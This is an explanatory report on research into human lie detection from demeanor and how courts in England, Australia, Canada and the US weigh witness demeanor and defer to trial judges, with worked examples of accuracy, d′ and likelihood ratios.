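# How well judges, juries and officials detect lies from demeanor

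## What demeanor evidence is and how lie detection is measured

Demeanor evidence is the impression a witness's face, body and voice make during testimony, as distinct from the words. Judges, jurors and officials who interview asylum seekers use it to help decide whether someone is telling the truth. For a long time few lawyers questioned the practice. Psychologists have since tested it in experiments, in which people distinguish lies from truths with an average accuracy of about 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. Lawyers and psychologists disagree about what that figure means for a courtroom.

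### Demeanor and content

In his lecture *Would you believe it?* (2022), Lord Leggatt, a judge of the United Kingdom's Supreme Court, uses "demeanor" to mean how a person looks and behaves when giving evidence. In a 2018 immigration appeal, quoted at length in the legal blog post *Miss Demeanour and her concertina*, he contrasted demeanor with the content of the evidence. In *Demeanor* (1991), the American law professor Olin Guy Wellborn divides it into three channels: face, body and voice. Voice here means the sound of speech, such as its pitch and pauses, but not the words.

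Suppose a witness says, "I left the office at six." A lawyer can check the content of that statement against the door log, what the witness told the police, and how long the work would have taken. The witness's demeanor is everything else that people in the courtroom saw and heard, such as the witness looking at the floor, flushing, and pausing for a long time before answering. A transcript records the content but almost none of the demeanor.

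Jurors may consider a witness's demeanor, such as a blush, even though no party has formally offered it as evidence and no judge has admitted it. Evidence ordinarily requires both steps, and Wellborn cites two earlier scholars, Jerome Michael and Mortimer Adler, for the view that demeanor is the only exception.

A cue is a single observable feature of speech or behavior that people think differs between lies and truths, such as averted eyes. The study of cues is wider than the study of demeanor, because some cues, such as a shortage of detail, belong to the content of a statement and would still be there in a transcript. In *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (2021), the communication researcher Timothy Levine argues that observers respond to a whole bundle of cues rather than to each one separately. Some people have a bundle that makes others believe them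 whether or not they are telling the truth, which Levine calls honest demeanor. An awkward person lacks it even when telling the truth.

Lawyers sometimes use "demeanor evidence" in another sense, for how a person acted outside court, during or after the event in question. An example is a neighbor's testimony that a widower seemed oddly calm on the night of the death. *Demeanour Evidence* (2016), a note on Canadian law, draws on an Ontario appeal judgment, *R v Wall*, to identify two invalid assumptions behind such testimony: that every event has a normal reaction, and that a person's outward reaction shows what the person feels.

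### Honesty and accuracy

A witness can mislead a court without lying. Canadian judges have the clearest vocabulary for this. A commentary from York University, *R v Perrone* (2015), sets out the distinction as the Ontario Court of Appeal drew it in 1995. Credibility concerns the witness's sincerity, meaning the willingness to say what the witness believes to be true. Reliability concerns the accuracy of the account, which depends on how well the witness observed the events, remembers them and can describe them. A pedestrian who honestly but wrongly swears that the light was green is credible and unreliable. (American writers, Wellborn among them, often stretch "credibility" to cover both.)

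Justice Watt held for the Ontario court that a witness who is not credible on a point cannot give reliable evidence on it, while a credible witness may still be unreliable. *La différence entre la crédibilité et la fiabilité* (2024) reproduces the passage. The rule is sensible for weighing testimony, since a court has no reason to rely on the word of someone it thinks is lying. But it is logically a little too strong, because a liar can be right by accident.

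Different facts bear on credibility and reliability. In *R v Tsang* (2024), usually cited as *R v Kruk*, the Supreme Court of Canada lists among the factors for credibility the consistency of the testimony, its plausibility, any motive to invent, and demeanor, but tells courts to give demeanor only cautious weight. For reliability, it lists the conditions in which the witness saw the events, the level of detail, the time that has passed and anything that may have tainted the memory. Demeanor can also bear on reliability. The court gives the example of a witness who seems sincere but hesitates, pauses at length and offers little detail. A judge may infer that this witness is honest but has a poor memory.

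Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes and intends. *Deceptively simple* (2013), by the psychologists Gordon Wright, Christopher Berry and Geoffrey Bird, uses a common definition of deception as a deliberate attempt, without warning, to make someone believe what the speaker thinks is untrue. Under this definition, the attempt need not succeed and the statement need not be false. A man who tells the police that his brother is in Leeds, while believing he is in London, is trying to deceive them even if the brother has in fact gone to Leeds. The pedestrian with the green light is not deceiving anyone in this sense, so an observer who could spot every lie would still believe that pedestrian and could still reach the wrong verdict.

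### The standard experiment

To test whether people can recognize lies, researchers need statements they already know to be true or false. They usually get them by instructing some volunteers, called senders, to lie or tell the truth. Other volunteers, called receivers, watch, listen to or read the statements and judge each one to be a lie or the truth. The researchers then compare these judgments with their record of which statements were lies.

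Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, gathered 206 reports of lie-detection experiments and described the typical one. About 41 receivers each judge 16 statements, each from a different sender and lasting a little under a minute. Most receivers are college students, and most see the sender on video with sound. They do not know the sender, and they have no polygraph, no training and no chance to replay the tape. In the great majority of samples, exactly half the statements were lies.

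Wright and colleagues ran a livelier version, with 51 adults seated in circles of five or six. Everyone first filled in a questionnaire, agreeing or disagreeing with statements such as one about banning smoking in public places. The researchers used these answers as the record of each person's real opinions. In each round, one player turned over a card that gave a topic and an instruction to lie or tell the truth, then argued for a false opinion or their real one for about 20 seconds. The others marked "truth" or "lie". Half of each player's turns were lies, though the researchers did not draw attention to this. The most believable speaker and the most accurate judge each won £50.

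Wellborn thinks these experiments resemble a trial more than one might expect, because testimony is also structured, public and self-conscious, and the jurors are also strangers to the speaker. But Wellborn also names four features of a trial that the typical experiment lacks: the other evidence in the case, cross-examination, deliberation among jurors, and witnesses who have rehearsed. Because senders in these studies either lie or speak sincerely, the results bear only on credibility. Testing whether observers can recognize an honest mistake requires a different kind of experiment.

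### Measuring accuracy

The simplest score is the percentage correct. Suppose a receiver, Ana, judges 20 statements, 10 truths and 10 lies. She marks 7 of the truths as true and 5 of the lies as lies, so she gets 12 out of 20 right, or 60%.

A score like that from one person means little. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the 20 statements would get 12 or more right about one time in four. Researchers therefore pool results from many receivers and many statements.

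The single percentage also combines accuracy on truths with accuracy on lies, which can differ. Ana accepted 7 of 10 truths (70%) and caught 5 of 10 lies (50%). *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection*, a methodological discussion, recommends reporting both figures as well as the overall one, since "lie detection" can otherwise mean any of them.

Ana's scores are uneven because she leans toward believing statements. She marked 12 of the 20 as true (the 7 truths she accepted and the 5 lies she missed) when only 10 were. This tendency to judge more statements true than the evidence warrants is called truth bias. Ben, a second invented receiver, is more suspicious. He catches 7 of the 10 lies but accepts only 5 of the 10 truths, so he marks just 8 statements as true. His percentage correct is also 60%. In a balanced test, Ana's trust helps her on truths as much as it hurts her on lies,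 so the overall score does not show the difference between her and Ben.

Once lies and truths are no longer equally common, it does. The base rate is the share of statements in a setting that are lies. Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, gives the rule that he and Hee Sun Park worked out for combining it with the two accuracies:

overall accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies)

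A judge who believes everyone is right about every truth and wrong about every lie. This judge scores 50% if half of the statements are lies and 90% if one in ten is a lie, but has no skill at telling lies from truths in either case.

By the same rule, where one statement in ten is a lie, Ana scores 68% and Ben 52%. Both score lower than a judge who believes everyone, who would get 90% without detecting any lies.

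| Invented observer | Accuracy on truths | Accuracy on lies | Overall, half lies | Overall, one lie in ten | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% | 50% | 60% | 68% | 0.52 |
| Ben | 50% | 70% | 60% | 52% | 0.52 |
| Judge who believes everyone | 100% | 0% | 50% | 90% | 0 |

In *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues* (Zheng, Rozenkrantz and Sharot, 2024), online players reported the color of a card and rated one another's honesty. About a quarter of the reports that players saw in the first experiment were lies, so anyone who trusted every report would have been right about 75% of the time. The researchers therefore scored players by d′ instead of the percentage they got right.

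The measure d′, pronounced "d-prime", comes from signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that separates an observer's ability to tell two things apart from the observer's tendency to favor one answer. If Ana judges a series of statements, each will strike her as more or less dishonest. Her impressions of truths form one bell curve and her impressions of lies another, and if she has any ability, the curve for lies sits a little higher on the scale. She draws a line and calls everything above it a lie. A trusting person puts the line high and a suspicious person puts it low. d′ is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations, so it stays the same when the line moves, even though her accuracy on truths and her accuracy on lies both change.

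The calculation needs two proportions. The hit rate is the share of lies that the observer calls lies, and the false-alarm rate is the share of truths that the observer wrongly calls lies. *The Connection Between Deception Detection and Financial Exploitation*, a study of younger and older adults, sets out the steps: convert each rate to a position on the standard bell curve, then subtract the second from the first. Ana's hit rate is 0.5, which falls at the center of the curve, position 0. Her false-alarm rate is 0.3, at position −0.52. Her d′ is 0 − (−0.52), or 0.52. Ben's rates are 0.7 and 0.5, at positions 0.52 and 0, and his d′ is 0.52 as well. They have the same ability and draw the line in different places. For the judge who believes everyone both rates are zero, so there is no difference between them and d′ is 0, however rare or common lies may be. (The curve has no position for a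 rate of exactly zero, so researchers substitute a small figure such as 0.01.)

An observer with no bias toward answering "truth" or "lie" would get 69% right in a balanced test with a d′ of 1, and 84% with a d′ of 2. Some studies ask receivers for a rating, say from 1 to 6, instead of a verdict. Researchers then report a related figure, d without the prime, which is the difference between the average ratings of truths and lies, also in standard deviations.

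Even d′ does not measure how often an accusation of lying is right, which matters to an accused person. In a balanced set of 100 statements, Ana would call 40 of them lies, and 25 of those would be lies. With the same ability, in a set of 100 with only 10 lies, she would call 32 statements lies, and 27 of those would be true. Where most people are honest, a modest ability to detect lies produces mostly false accusations. Outside the laboratory, people judging whether someone is lying rarely know the base rate of lies.

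### Three positions

The traditional position is that demeanor is valuable evidence. In a 1950 book that Wellborn quotes, the American appeals judge Jerome Frank wrote that a speaker's intonation, fidgeting, yawns and use of the eyes are imperfect guides but "often immensely helpful". The same belief long supported appellate deference, the reluctance of appeal courts to overturn a trial court's findings of fact. Wellborn restates this belief as a prediction that ordinary people will judge honesty significantly more accurately when they can see a witness's demeanor than when they cannot. The prediction holds only if observers who see the witness outperform people who only read the words, so a d′ above zero is not enough to support it.

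Sceptics such as Wellborn and Leggatt hold that demeanor is close to worthless for telling whether someone is lying, and may mislead. Leggatt argues that whether watching a witness helps is a question of fact about human beings, which can be settled by experiments but not by centuries of judicial agreement. The sceptics would have judges look at the content of testimony and compare it with the other evidence, so they do not say that courts cannot detect lies.

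Others accept that untrained students are poor at detecting laboratory lies but argue that demeanor may still be useful to skilled observers in real cases. This idea comes mainly from the psychologist Paul Ekman. As Bond and DePaulo describe his theory, a liar with a lot to lose has to hide strong feelings, including fear or guilt about the lie, and some of that feeling may show in behavior. Ekman agrees that no sign of deceit is foolproof. A student instructed by a card to lie about smoking bans has little feeling to hide, and critics of the laboratory work add that such lies are permitted, carry small penalties and involve little real conversation. Wright and colleagues reject most of these objections but share the concern about the lack of conversation.

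An average close to chance does not refute this position, because the studies behind it used mostly students and many trivial lies. Its defenders need to show a high d′ among experienced observers judging people with something to lose. That is hard to show in real cases, because someone must first establish who was lying from evidence other than demeanor.

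## The courts' case for watching witnesses, and why appeal judges defer

Appeal judges rarely see a witness. They work from a transcript, the documents and the trial judge's reasons. The traditional argument for demeanor starts from what the transcript leaves out. Lord Shaw made this argument in *Clarke v Edinburgh Tramways* (1919), a decision of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. He said that witnesses may leave an impression through their manner, their hesitation and "even the turns of an eyelid", which "can never be repeated in the printed page". Leggatt, who quotes the passage, calls it undeniably true and objects only to the unspoken assumption that such impressions are a reliable way to judge honesty.

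### What the transcript leaves out

Isaac Isaacs, an Australian judge, gave a fuller version of this argument in a 1908 matrimonial case. Justice McHugh quoted it with approval almost a century later in the High Court of Australia's decision in *Fox v Percy* (2003), in an opinion separate from that of Gleeson, Gummow and Kirby. Isaacs argued that a witness's looks, gestures, tone, hesitation or even unusual eagerness to answer can lead a judge to find a meaning in the witness's words that nobody could get from reading them. He accepted that this "unrecorded material" counts for very little in some cases. In others it may be the most important material, and an appeal court that reverses the trial judge does so without it.

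Courts argue that watching a witness might help a judge tell whether the witness is lying and what the witness means. What a witness meant was central to an American employment case. In 1975 a schoolteacher named Anderson applied to run the recreation programs of Bessemer City, North Carolina. The four men on the selection committee chose a younger man, and the one woman, Auddie Boone, voted for Anderson. Anderson sued for sex discrimination. She argued in part that the committee had asked only her whether her spouse approved of the application. Boone testified that nobody had asked the men this in the same way, but she recalled making a "comment" to the successful candidate about his new bride. The trial judge took the comment for a joke. A federal appeals court took the same testimony as proof that the committee had raised the matter with a man too, and it reversed the trial judge's decision.

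In *Anderson v. Bessemer City*, Justice White (1985), writing for the US Supreme Court, restored the trial judge's finding. He conceded in his opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, that nobody could tell from the paper record whether the trial judge had understood the remark correctly. But he found it "easy to imagine" that Boone's tone of voice had settled the question. This is a good argument for hearing a witness, and the lie-detection experiments do not undermine it, because a listener who is bad at catching liars may still recognize a joke. However, it supports listening to witnesses more than watching their faces, and White was only supposing what Boone's tone might have been.

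Earlier judges claimed more for demeanor. Lord Halsbury, in a 1904 decision that McHugh also quotes, gave "the greatest weight" to the findings of a court that had watched the witnesses, because watching helped it to judge their "veracity and accuracy". In this report's terms, he thought demeanor was a guide to both credibility and reliability. But he added that once everyone accepts that a witness is truthful, appeal judges can draw conclusions from the testimony as well as the trial judge can.

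The belief that judges must watch witnesses to assess their credibility still determines the outcome of some cases. Barthel (2026), in *Does Accuracy of WCJ Credibility Assessments Justify Using Them as Lie Detectors?*, describes a recent workers' compensation claim in California, *Orozco v. County of Monterey*. Neither side called witnesses. Each gave the judge a written summary of what its witnesses would have said, and the judge concluded from these summaries that the claim was filed on time. The appeals board held that the judge could not decide whom to believe without observing the witnesses. Barthel, a lawyer in the field, thinks the board has the science wrong.

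### How deference works

Lord Sumner turned the belief into a rule for appeals in *Hontestroom* (1927). He said that judges who have not seen the witnesses are in "a permanent position of disadvantage". They should reverse the trial judge's conclusions only if that judge has failed to use the advantage of seeing the witnesses or has "palpably misused" it.

English appeal judges now follow a more detailed procedure, which Lord Justice Miles (2026), in *Singh v Bains*, assembles from earlier decisions. They first look for an identifiable error by the trial judge, such as getting the law wrong, making a crucial finding with no basis in the evidence, or plainly misunderstanding or ignoring something relevant. If they find none, they ask whether the decision was "plainly wrong", which here means that no reasonable judge could have reached it. Suppose three appeal judges read the papers and feel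 sure that two business partners made a deal, but the trial judge found that they did not. The finding still stands if a reasonable judge could have made it.

Appeal judges must also assume that the trial judge considered all the evidence, even evidence the judgment doesn't mention. But if the trial judge passed over apparently compelling evidence for the other side without explaining why, the appeal court may infer that the judge overlooked it.

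In the United States, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 52(a)(6) bars an appeals court from setting aside a trial judge's findings of fact unless they are "clearly erroneous". The appeals court must also give due regard to the trial court's opportunity to judge the witnesses' credibility. White explained in *Anderson* that a finding is clearly erroneous when the appeal judges, after reviewing all the evidence, firmly believe that the trial judge made a mistake. If the evidence reasonably supports two readings, the trial judge's choice between them stands.

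White applied this test to every finding of fact, including those that rest entirely on documents. But he held that findings about the credibility of witnesses deserve "even greater deference", since only the trial judge hears their tone of voice and sees their demeanor. This extra deference can persist even when an appeals court reviews the facts for itself. In one libel case, a federal appeals court examined the record afresh, as the constitutional rules on libel required, but said that it "must leave questions of demeanor to the trier of fact".

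### Four reasons, and how many need demeanor

Modern judges give reasons for deference beyond Lord Shaw's point about a witness's eyelid. Without those reasons, evidence that demeanor is a poor guide to honesty would undermine the whole system of appeals. Lord Justice Popplewell (2026) gave four in *Kerish International Motors Agency v Opel Automobile GmbH* in July 2026, and Lady Justice Falk (2026) quoted them in full thirteen days later in *E J W Builders Limited & Anor v Audrey Marshall & Ors*.

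Kerish, a car dealer in Ramallah, wanted compensation after Opel ended its dealership. Its claim depended on Palestinian law, and English courts treat foreign law as a question of fact. Each side called an expert. The trial judge found both well qualified but preferred Opel's. Although the dispute was over which expert had the law right, Popplewell thought Kerish faced a "formidable task" in attacking the finding.

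His first reason is that the trial judge heard the witnesses live, under cross-examination. He said a transcript does not capture the atmosphere of the courtroom or the subtleties of how people gave their evidence. This is Lord Shaw's argument again. It depends mostly on demeanor, but cross-examination also tests the content of the evidence. The judge in *Kerish* could follow how each expert's opinion stood up to questions, although a careful reader of the transcript could follow much of that too.

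Popplewell then borrowed a point from an earlier judge, Lord Hoffmann, that written findings are always incomplete. A "penumbra of imprecision" surrounds them, because no judgment can record exactly how much weight each piece of evidence carried. What goes unrecorded may include demeanor, but it may also include a sense of how an email fits with a bank statement, so this reason for deference would hold even if demeanor were proved worthless. However, if a witness's manner misled the judge, nobody would notice the mistake in the unwritten part of the reasoning.

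The other two reasons do not depend on demeanor. The first is that the trial judge has spent days or weeks on the whole case, while an appeal court sees selected passages, which Lord Justice Lewison has called "island-hopping". The second is that repeating the trial judge's work would use up the appeal courts' limited time and seldom change the result. On this point Popplewell again quoted Lewison, who described the trial as "the first and last night of the show". White had made similar points in *Anderson*, arguing that trial judges become expert at finding facts and that parties who have put all their effort into persuading one judge should not have to persuade three more.

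If an appeal court had a complete video of the trial, it could see witnesses' eyelids and hear their tone of voice. It would still lack the trial judge's familiarity with the case unless it watched the entire recording, which would amount to repeating the trial. Most appellate deference could therefore survive even if courts stopped believing that demeanor reveals lies. But the extra protection for findings about credibility, such as the second layer of deference in *Anderson*, would lose its main support.

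### Deference in a recent English appeal

*Singh v Bains*, decided in April 2026, is a typical dispute over credibility. Sukhwinder Singh claimed that Makhan Singh Bains had orally agreed to give him half the shares in a retail company. Eight witnesses took up seven of the trial's nine days. The judge believed Bains. Singh's story had kept changing. His lawyers' first letter dated the agreement to late 2014, but at trial he said the two men had been equal partners since 2010. He had also described another company as his own until the trial, when he said it had always belonged to both of them.

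Miles had doubts about the trial judge's method. The judge had assessed the witnesses one at a time, whereas Miles would have preferred him to go through the events in order, testing each account against the documents, the undisputed facts and how likely it was given what the court knew about the people and circumstances. The judge had also looked for guidance in rules meant for cases in which a court cannot decide between two versions. The appeal still failed. Miles noted that the trial judge had watched the witnesses and had based his conclusions partly on the way they gave evidence. In a case like this, transcripts were "no substitute" for hearing the evidence. Miles was not surprised that such appeals seldom succeed.

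It is hard to say how much the judge gained by watching. Someone who had never met Singh could have found the contradictions that damaged his case, because they were in a letter, a formal statement of claim and a witness statement. Bains gave evidence through an interpreter, so the judge heard his evidence in the interpreter's words while watching him. The judge found Bains truthful in general but rejected as incredible his claim that his wife had discussed dividing the business without his instructions. Miles nevertheless thought the judge was entitled to concentrate on what the witnesses said, because few documents recorded what the two men had intended.

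### Where deference gives way

In 1992, Barbara Fox was riding a draught horse up a narrow country road in New South Wales when she collided with a van driven by Megan Percy. Each woman swore that she had been on her own side of the road. At the trial seven years later, the judge believed Fox and the friend who had been riding behind her. He also accepted a sketch in a police constable's notebook, which showed ten metres of skid marks running straight back from the van, all on Percy's side of the road.

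The state's Court of Appeal reversed the decision by two votes to one, and in *Fox v Percy* the High Court upheld the reversal. Gleeson and colleagues agreed that appeal judges must allow for the trial judge's advantages. But they held that an appeal court must act on its own conclusion when undeniable facts contradict a finding, even a finding about whom to believe. In rare cases it must also do so when the finding is "glaringly improbable" or goes against compelling inferences. Fox suggested that Percy had steered back to her own side after the impact. The judges answered that the skid marks would then have run at an angle.

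The trial judge's mistake doesn't mean that anyone lied. Fox and her friend may have sincerely believed their account, but it was unreliable.

Besides the skid marks, Gleeson and colleagues noted scientific research that cast doubt on whether judges, or anyone else, can accurately spot a lie from how a witness looks. They said this research had encouraged judges to reason as far as possible from established facts, the logic of events and contemporaneous documents (records made at the time, usually before any dispute arose). They also quoted an English judge, Lord Justice Atkin, who held in 1924 that an ounce of merit in the evidence itself, as compared with the known facts, "is worth pounds of demeanour". Judges' doubts about demeanor are therefore nearly as old as *Clarke*. McHugh, who defended the traditional rule, reached the same result as Gleeson and colleagues but called the case a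 rare exception.

A tax appeal from May 2026 went further. Lin Jum Cheung had received about 32.8 million Australian dollars over eleven years from a supermarket business in Vanuatu, and had filed no tax returns. He said the money was a series of gifts from his sister, its sole owner. The trial judge found the sister "a most impressive witness" and remarked on her courtesy, modesty and sense of humor. When her son emotionally denied that Cheung owned any of the business, the judge saw "absolute and transparent honesty", and he accepted the family's account.

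In *Commissioner of Taxation v Cheung*, appeal judges Charlesworth, Goodman and Horan (2026) overturned the trial judge's decision. The trial judge had found that Cheung joined the business in 1978 to help his sister after her marriage broke down, but Cheung had accepted in cross-examination that he started in 1974, when she was still with her husband. According to the tax office's record of a 2015 interview, he had also said that he received a share of the profits. *When should an appellate court disbelieve witnesses it never saw?*, a commentary by the tax lawyer Ahmed (2026), lists further documents, including a visa application that named Cheung as the owner and a credit card application that gave his salary as $500,000.

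The trial judge had made little or no attempt to reconcile his view of the witnesses with such evidence. Charlesworth and colleagues held that this was a misuse of the trial judge's advantage, the exception Lord Sumner had allowed for in 1927. They would have overturned the findings as glaringly improbable in any case. They also said that when a taxpayer has to prove an account, the court should find and examine the gaps and inconsistencies in it before deciding that the witnesses are honest.

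Ahmed asks whether demeanor alone can still outweigh documents that contradict a witness, and reads *Cheung* as nearly ruling this out. That reading may be a little too broad. Australian law put the burden of proof on Cheung, who had to show that the tax assessment was wrong, so every unexplained document counted against him. Australian appeal courts also have to weigh the evidence and reach their own conclusions, whereas an English appeal court asks whether a reasonable judge could have made the finding.

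In *Singh v Bains*, too, some records contradicted the trial judge's conclusion. Filings at the companies registry named Singh as joint holder of the company's only share, but the judge found that the accountant had probably made them on Singh's own instructions. The appeal court deferred to the judge, who had addressed the contrary records. The Australian decision was overturned because the trial judge had not done so.

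### Defenses that do not depend on accuracy

Some people also defend live testimony for reasons that don't depend on anyone being able to spot a liar. Their arguments support holding a hearing in person, but not treating a witness's manner as evidence.

One such argument concerns the right to confront an accuser, which the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives to defendants in criminal cases. If the state seeks to imprison someone on another person's word, it is fair that the accuser should make the accusation openly and answer questions about it, even if jurors learn nothing from the accuser's face. Courts sometimes mix this argument about fairness with claims about the value of seeing a witness's face. In *R v NS*, a Canadian case about a veiled witness, the judges tied the defendant's right to a fair trial to the supposed value of seeing her face.

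Another argument is that public testimony discourages lying. A witness in court has taken an oath, risks prosecution for perjury, and may have to speak in front of people who know what happened. If this pressure works, it lowers the base rate of lies. A trusting observer like the invented Ana would then make fewer mistakes without becoming any better at detecting lies. Experiments on observers cannot show whether witnesses lie less in court than on paper.

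The same pressure can unsettle an honest witness. In a 2021 family case that Leggatt quotes, the English Court of Appeal held that where documents are unlikely to settle the facts, a judge may consider the impression a witness makes but must allow for the strain of giving evidence.

Testifying in person also gives people the dignity of being heard. A parent who may lose a child, or a defendant who may go to prison, can speak directly to the person who will decide and see that person listening. This matters to the losing side as well as the winning one. A judge can respect it by listening closely and asking questions, then deciding the case on the documents.

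## The sceptics' evidence on how well people detect lies

Unlike those defenses of live hearings, the traditional case for demeanor depends on people being able to spot a liar. The sceptics' main evidence against it is a 2006 meta-analysis by the psychologists Bond and DePaulo, which statistically combined the results of many experiments. They did this because a typical lie-detection experiment is too small to settle much, since its average can shift by several points depending on who took part.

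### The 2006 meta-analysis

Bond and DePaulo looked for every English-language report available to them before September 2005, published or not, that measured how accurately people distinguished lies from truths. They left out experiments in which people judged only lies or only truths, had training or instructions about what to watch for, or already knew the speaker. They also left out judgments made with an aid, such as a polygraph or a formal method of scoring a transcript, and judgments made by or about people younger than 17. The remaining studies tested how well ordinary adults can judge a stranger on the spot.

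The search produced 206 documents, the earliest from 1941, covering 24,483 receivers and 4,435 senders. Seventy-three of the documents were unpublished. Journals may prefer striking results, which would distort an average based on published work alone, but accuracy in the unpublished studies was almost the same as in the published ones.

People judging the statements were right 54% of the time. They correctly classified 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, slightly worse than chance. They did worse on lies because of truth bias, judging about 56% of all statements to be true. Even with this bias, they disbelieved nearly four in ten true statements.

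With so many judgments, chance cannot explain why the average is four points above 50%. When Bond and DePaulo gave more weight to the more precise studies, the average was 53.5%, with a margin of error of less than 0.2 percentage points. Laypeople therefore do a little better than chance, and *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) goes slightly too far in describing them as no better.

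Results also varied little from one experiment to another. Average accuracy in the groups of receivers ranged from 31% to 73%, but half of the groups averaged between 50% and 58%, and fewer than one in seven exceeded 60%. The standard deviation was 6.1 points. Some of that variation is chance, because even groups with equal ability will rarely get identical scores. Bond and DePaulo estimated that chance accounted for 45% of the variance, which leaves a true standard deviation of about 4.5 points. If the true averages follow a bell curve, roughly two-thirds of them lie between 49.5% and 58.5%. The most extreme averages came from small studies. In the study with the most judgments, 161 receivers made 10,304 judgments and were right 54.3% of the time.

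This steadiness makes it harder to blame the low average on a flaw in one kind of experiment. According to Bond and DePaulo, researchers who disliked the result had often identified such a flaw and run a new study to correct it. Some found higher accuracy, but none found it high enough to be of much practical use.

### How much a verdict of "lying" is worth

Suppose an employer investigating a theft thinks there is a 50% chance that a night porter is lying about where he was. An observer of average ability watches the porter's interview and decides that he is lying. How much more suspicious should the employer become?

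Average observers call 47% of liars liars, but they also call 39% of truth-tellers liars. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 1.2. This is the likelihood ratio, the number of times more probable the verdict is if the person is lying than if the person is honest. To use it, the employer turns the original suspicion into odds and multiplies:

new odds of lying = old odds of lying × likelihood ratio

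A suspicion of 50% means odds of 1 to 1. The verdict raises them to 1.2 to 1, or about 55%. If the employer had begun with a suspicion of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, the verdict would have raised the odds to 1.2 to 9, or about 12%.

Among 1,000 employees of whom 100 are lying, the second result means 47 correct accusations and 351 false ones.

An observer's judgment that someone is honest is equally weak evidence. Observers believe 53% of liars and 61% of truth-tellers, so if an observer believes someone, a 50% chance that the person is lying falls to about 46%, and a 10% chance falls to about 9%.

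Bond and DePaulo found that, in the 187 groups that judged equal numbers of lies and truths, people were right 55.8% of the time when they called a statement a lie and 54.1% when they called it truthful.

These figures come from people who had to give a verdict on every statement. A judge can instead call a witness a liar only when the signs are strong, and this caution makes an accusation slightly more reliable. Bond and DePaulo put the average d′ at 0.24, less than half the figure for the invented observers Ana and Ben. An observer with that ability who accused only 5% of honest people would catch about 8% of liars, assuming that impressions of lies and truths form two bell curves of the same width. The likelihood ratio rises to 1.6. An accusation would then raise a 50% suspicion to 62% and a 10% suspicion to 15%, but 92% of liars would go undetected.

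### A small percentage and a "nontrivial" effect

Bond and DePaulo also call people's ability to tell lies from truths "nontrivial", a word that defenders of demeanor could fairly quote. Bond and DePaulo were trying to resolve a conflict between earlier reviews. Two reviews that counted correct verdicts had found averages of about 57%, and psychologists came to take it almost for granted that people are bad at detecting lies. But three reviews that included honesty ratings had found values of d between 0.86 and 1.14, which are very large effects for social psychology and suggested that people are good at detecting lies.

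The larger collection of studies removed most of the conflict. The average d was only about 0.35 in the 107 groups that used rating scales, and about 0.40 across all 384 groups. Bond and DePaulo placed the 0.40 average near the 60th percentile of average effects in 474 areas of research in social psychology.

An effect of that size is compatible with 54% accuracy because d depends on how much receivers differ. Receivers judged 61% of truths and 53% of lies to be true, a gap of 8 percentage points. Researchers calculate d by dividing this gap by a standard deviation, usually the standard deviation of receivers' scores. If that is 20 points, d is 8 ÷ 20, or 0.40. Twenty points is realistic when each person judges only eight truths and eight lies, since chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 17 points.

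The measure d′ instead compares the gap with how much individual statements vary in apparent honesty. Because they vary a lot, d′ is only 0.24.

The 60th percentile therefore means that, compared with other effects in social psychology, the difference between people's reactions to lies and to truths is fairly easy to find in a group average. A psychologist asking whether any difference exists has good reason to call this one nontrivial. But a court has to decide about one witness, so the likelihood ratio of 1.2 is more useful there.

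### Observers differ in suspicion and speakers in apparent honesty

An average can hide a minority of people who are excellent at detecting lies. If some judges were right 80% of the time, the students' average of 54% would be a poor guide to those judges' accuracy.

The 2006 analysis already gave some reason to doubt this. In experiments where receivers caught more of the lies, they also tended to disbelieve more of the truths. The correlation between accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths was −0.53, where −1 would be a perfect trade-off. If some groups of receivers had been much more skilled than others, they would have done better on both. Bond and DePaulo concluded that the groups differed mainly in how suspicious they were.

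In 2008 the two psychologists examined how much individuals differ in accuracy. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports that they devised a new statistical method to estimate this. They needed one because some people score well on a short test by luck. Suppose 100 people each have a 54% chance of judging any statement correctly, and each judges 16 statements. About seven of them will get at least 12 right, a score of 75% or more. Anyone who looked only at the scores might conclude that these seven were unusually good at detecting lies.

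Bond and DePaulo found that observers hardly differ in their skill at detecting lies once chance is accounted for. Observers differ more in how readily they believe people, and speakers differ greatly in how honest they seem.

Ekman and another psychologist, Maureen O'Sullivan, had argued that a small number of people with long experience of certain kinds of lies detect them very accurately. O'Sullivan told Science News that there are real differences in ability "if you pick your subjects appropriately". Picking people for their high scores will also pick some who were just lucky, so the claim depends on whether the high scorers can repeat their scores on new statements.

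The differences between speakers are more troubling for a court. Levine attributes an honest demeanor to a combination of 11 behaviors and impressions, so some witnesses are more likely to be believed, and awkward ones less likely, for reasons that have little to do with whether their testimony is true.

Asking more people to watch does not remove this problem, because they all see the same awkward man. If the porter's manner misleads one of them, it will probably mislead others. If twelve observers judged him independently and all decided that he was lying, the employer could multiply the odds by 1.2 twelve times, and a 50% suspicion would rise to about 90%. Agreement among twelve people who watched the same interview is much weaker evidence.

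Speakers may also differ in how well they lie. Levine suggests that a few people lie so badly that they usually give themselves away, while most liars look no different from honest people. This fits Bond and DePaulo's finding that observers catch 47% of liars. Observers accuse 39% of honest speakers, so they would catch 47% of liars if one liar in eight were unmistakable and they accused the other seven at that same 39% rate. A judge who watched one of these transparent liars would then learn far more than a ratio of 1.2 implies, but would have difficulty knowing that the speaker was one of them, since observers also accuse many honest speakers.

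### What equal numbers of lies and truths hide

In 343 of the 384 groups that Bond and DePaulo analyzed, exactly half of the statements were lies. Few real settings have such an even split. According to Levine's truth-default theory, most of what people say to one another is honest, so people presume honesty unless something makes them suspicious. This presumption is usually correct, but it makes them vulnerable to the occasional lie.

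*A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), by Levine and his colleague Kim Serota, re-examines Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis in light of this theory. It focuses on truth bias, the consequences of using equal numbers of lies and truths, and the veracity effect, which is the finding that people judge truths more accurately than lies, as in the 61% and 47% accuracy rates above.

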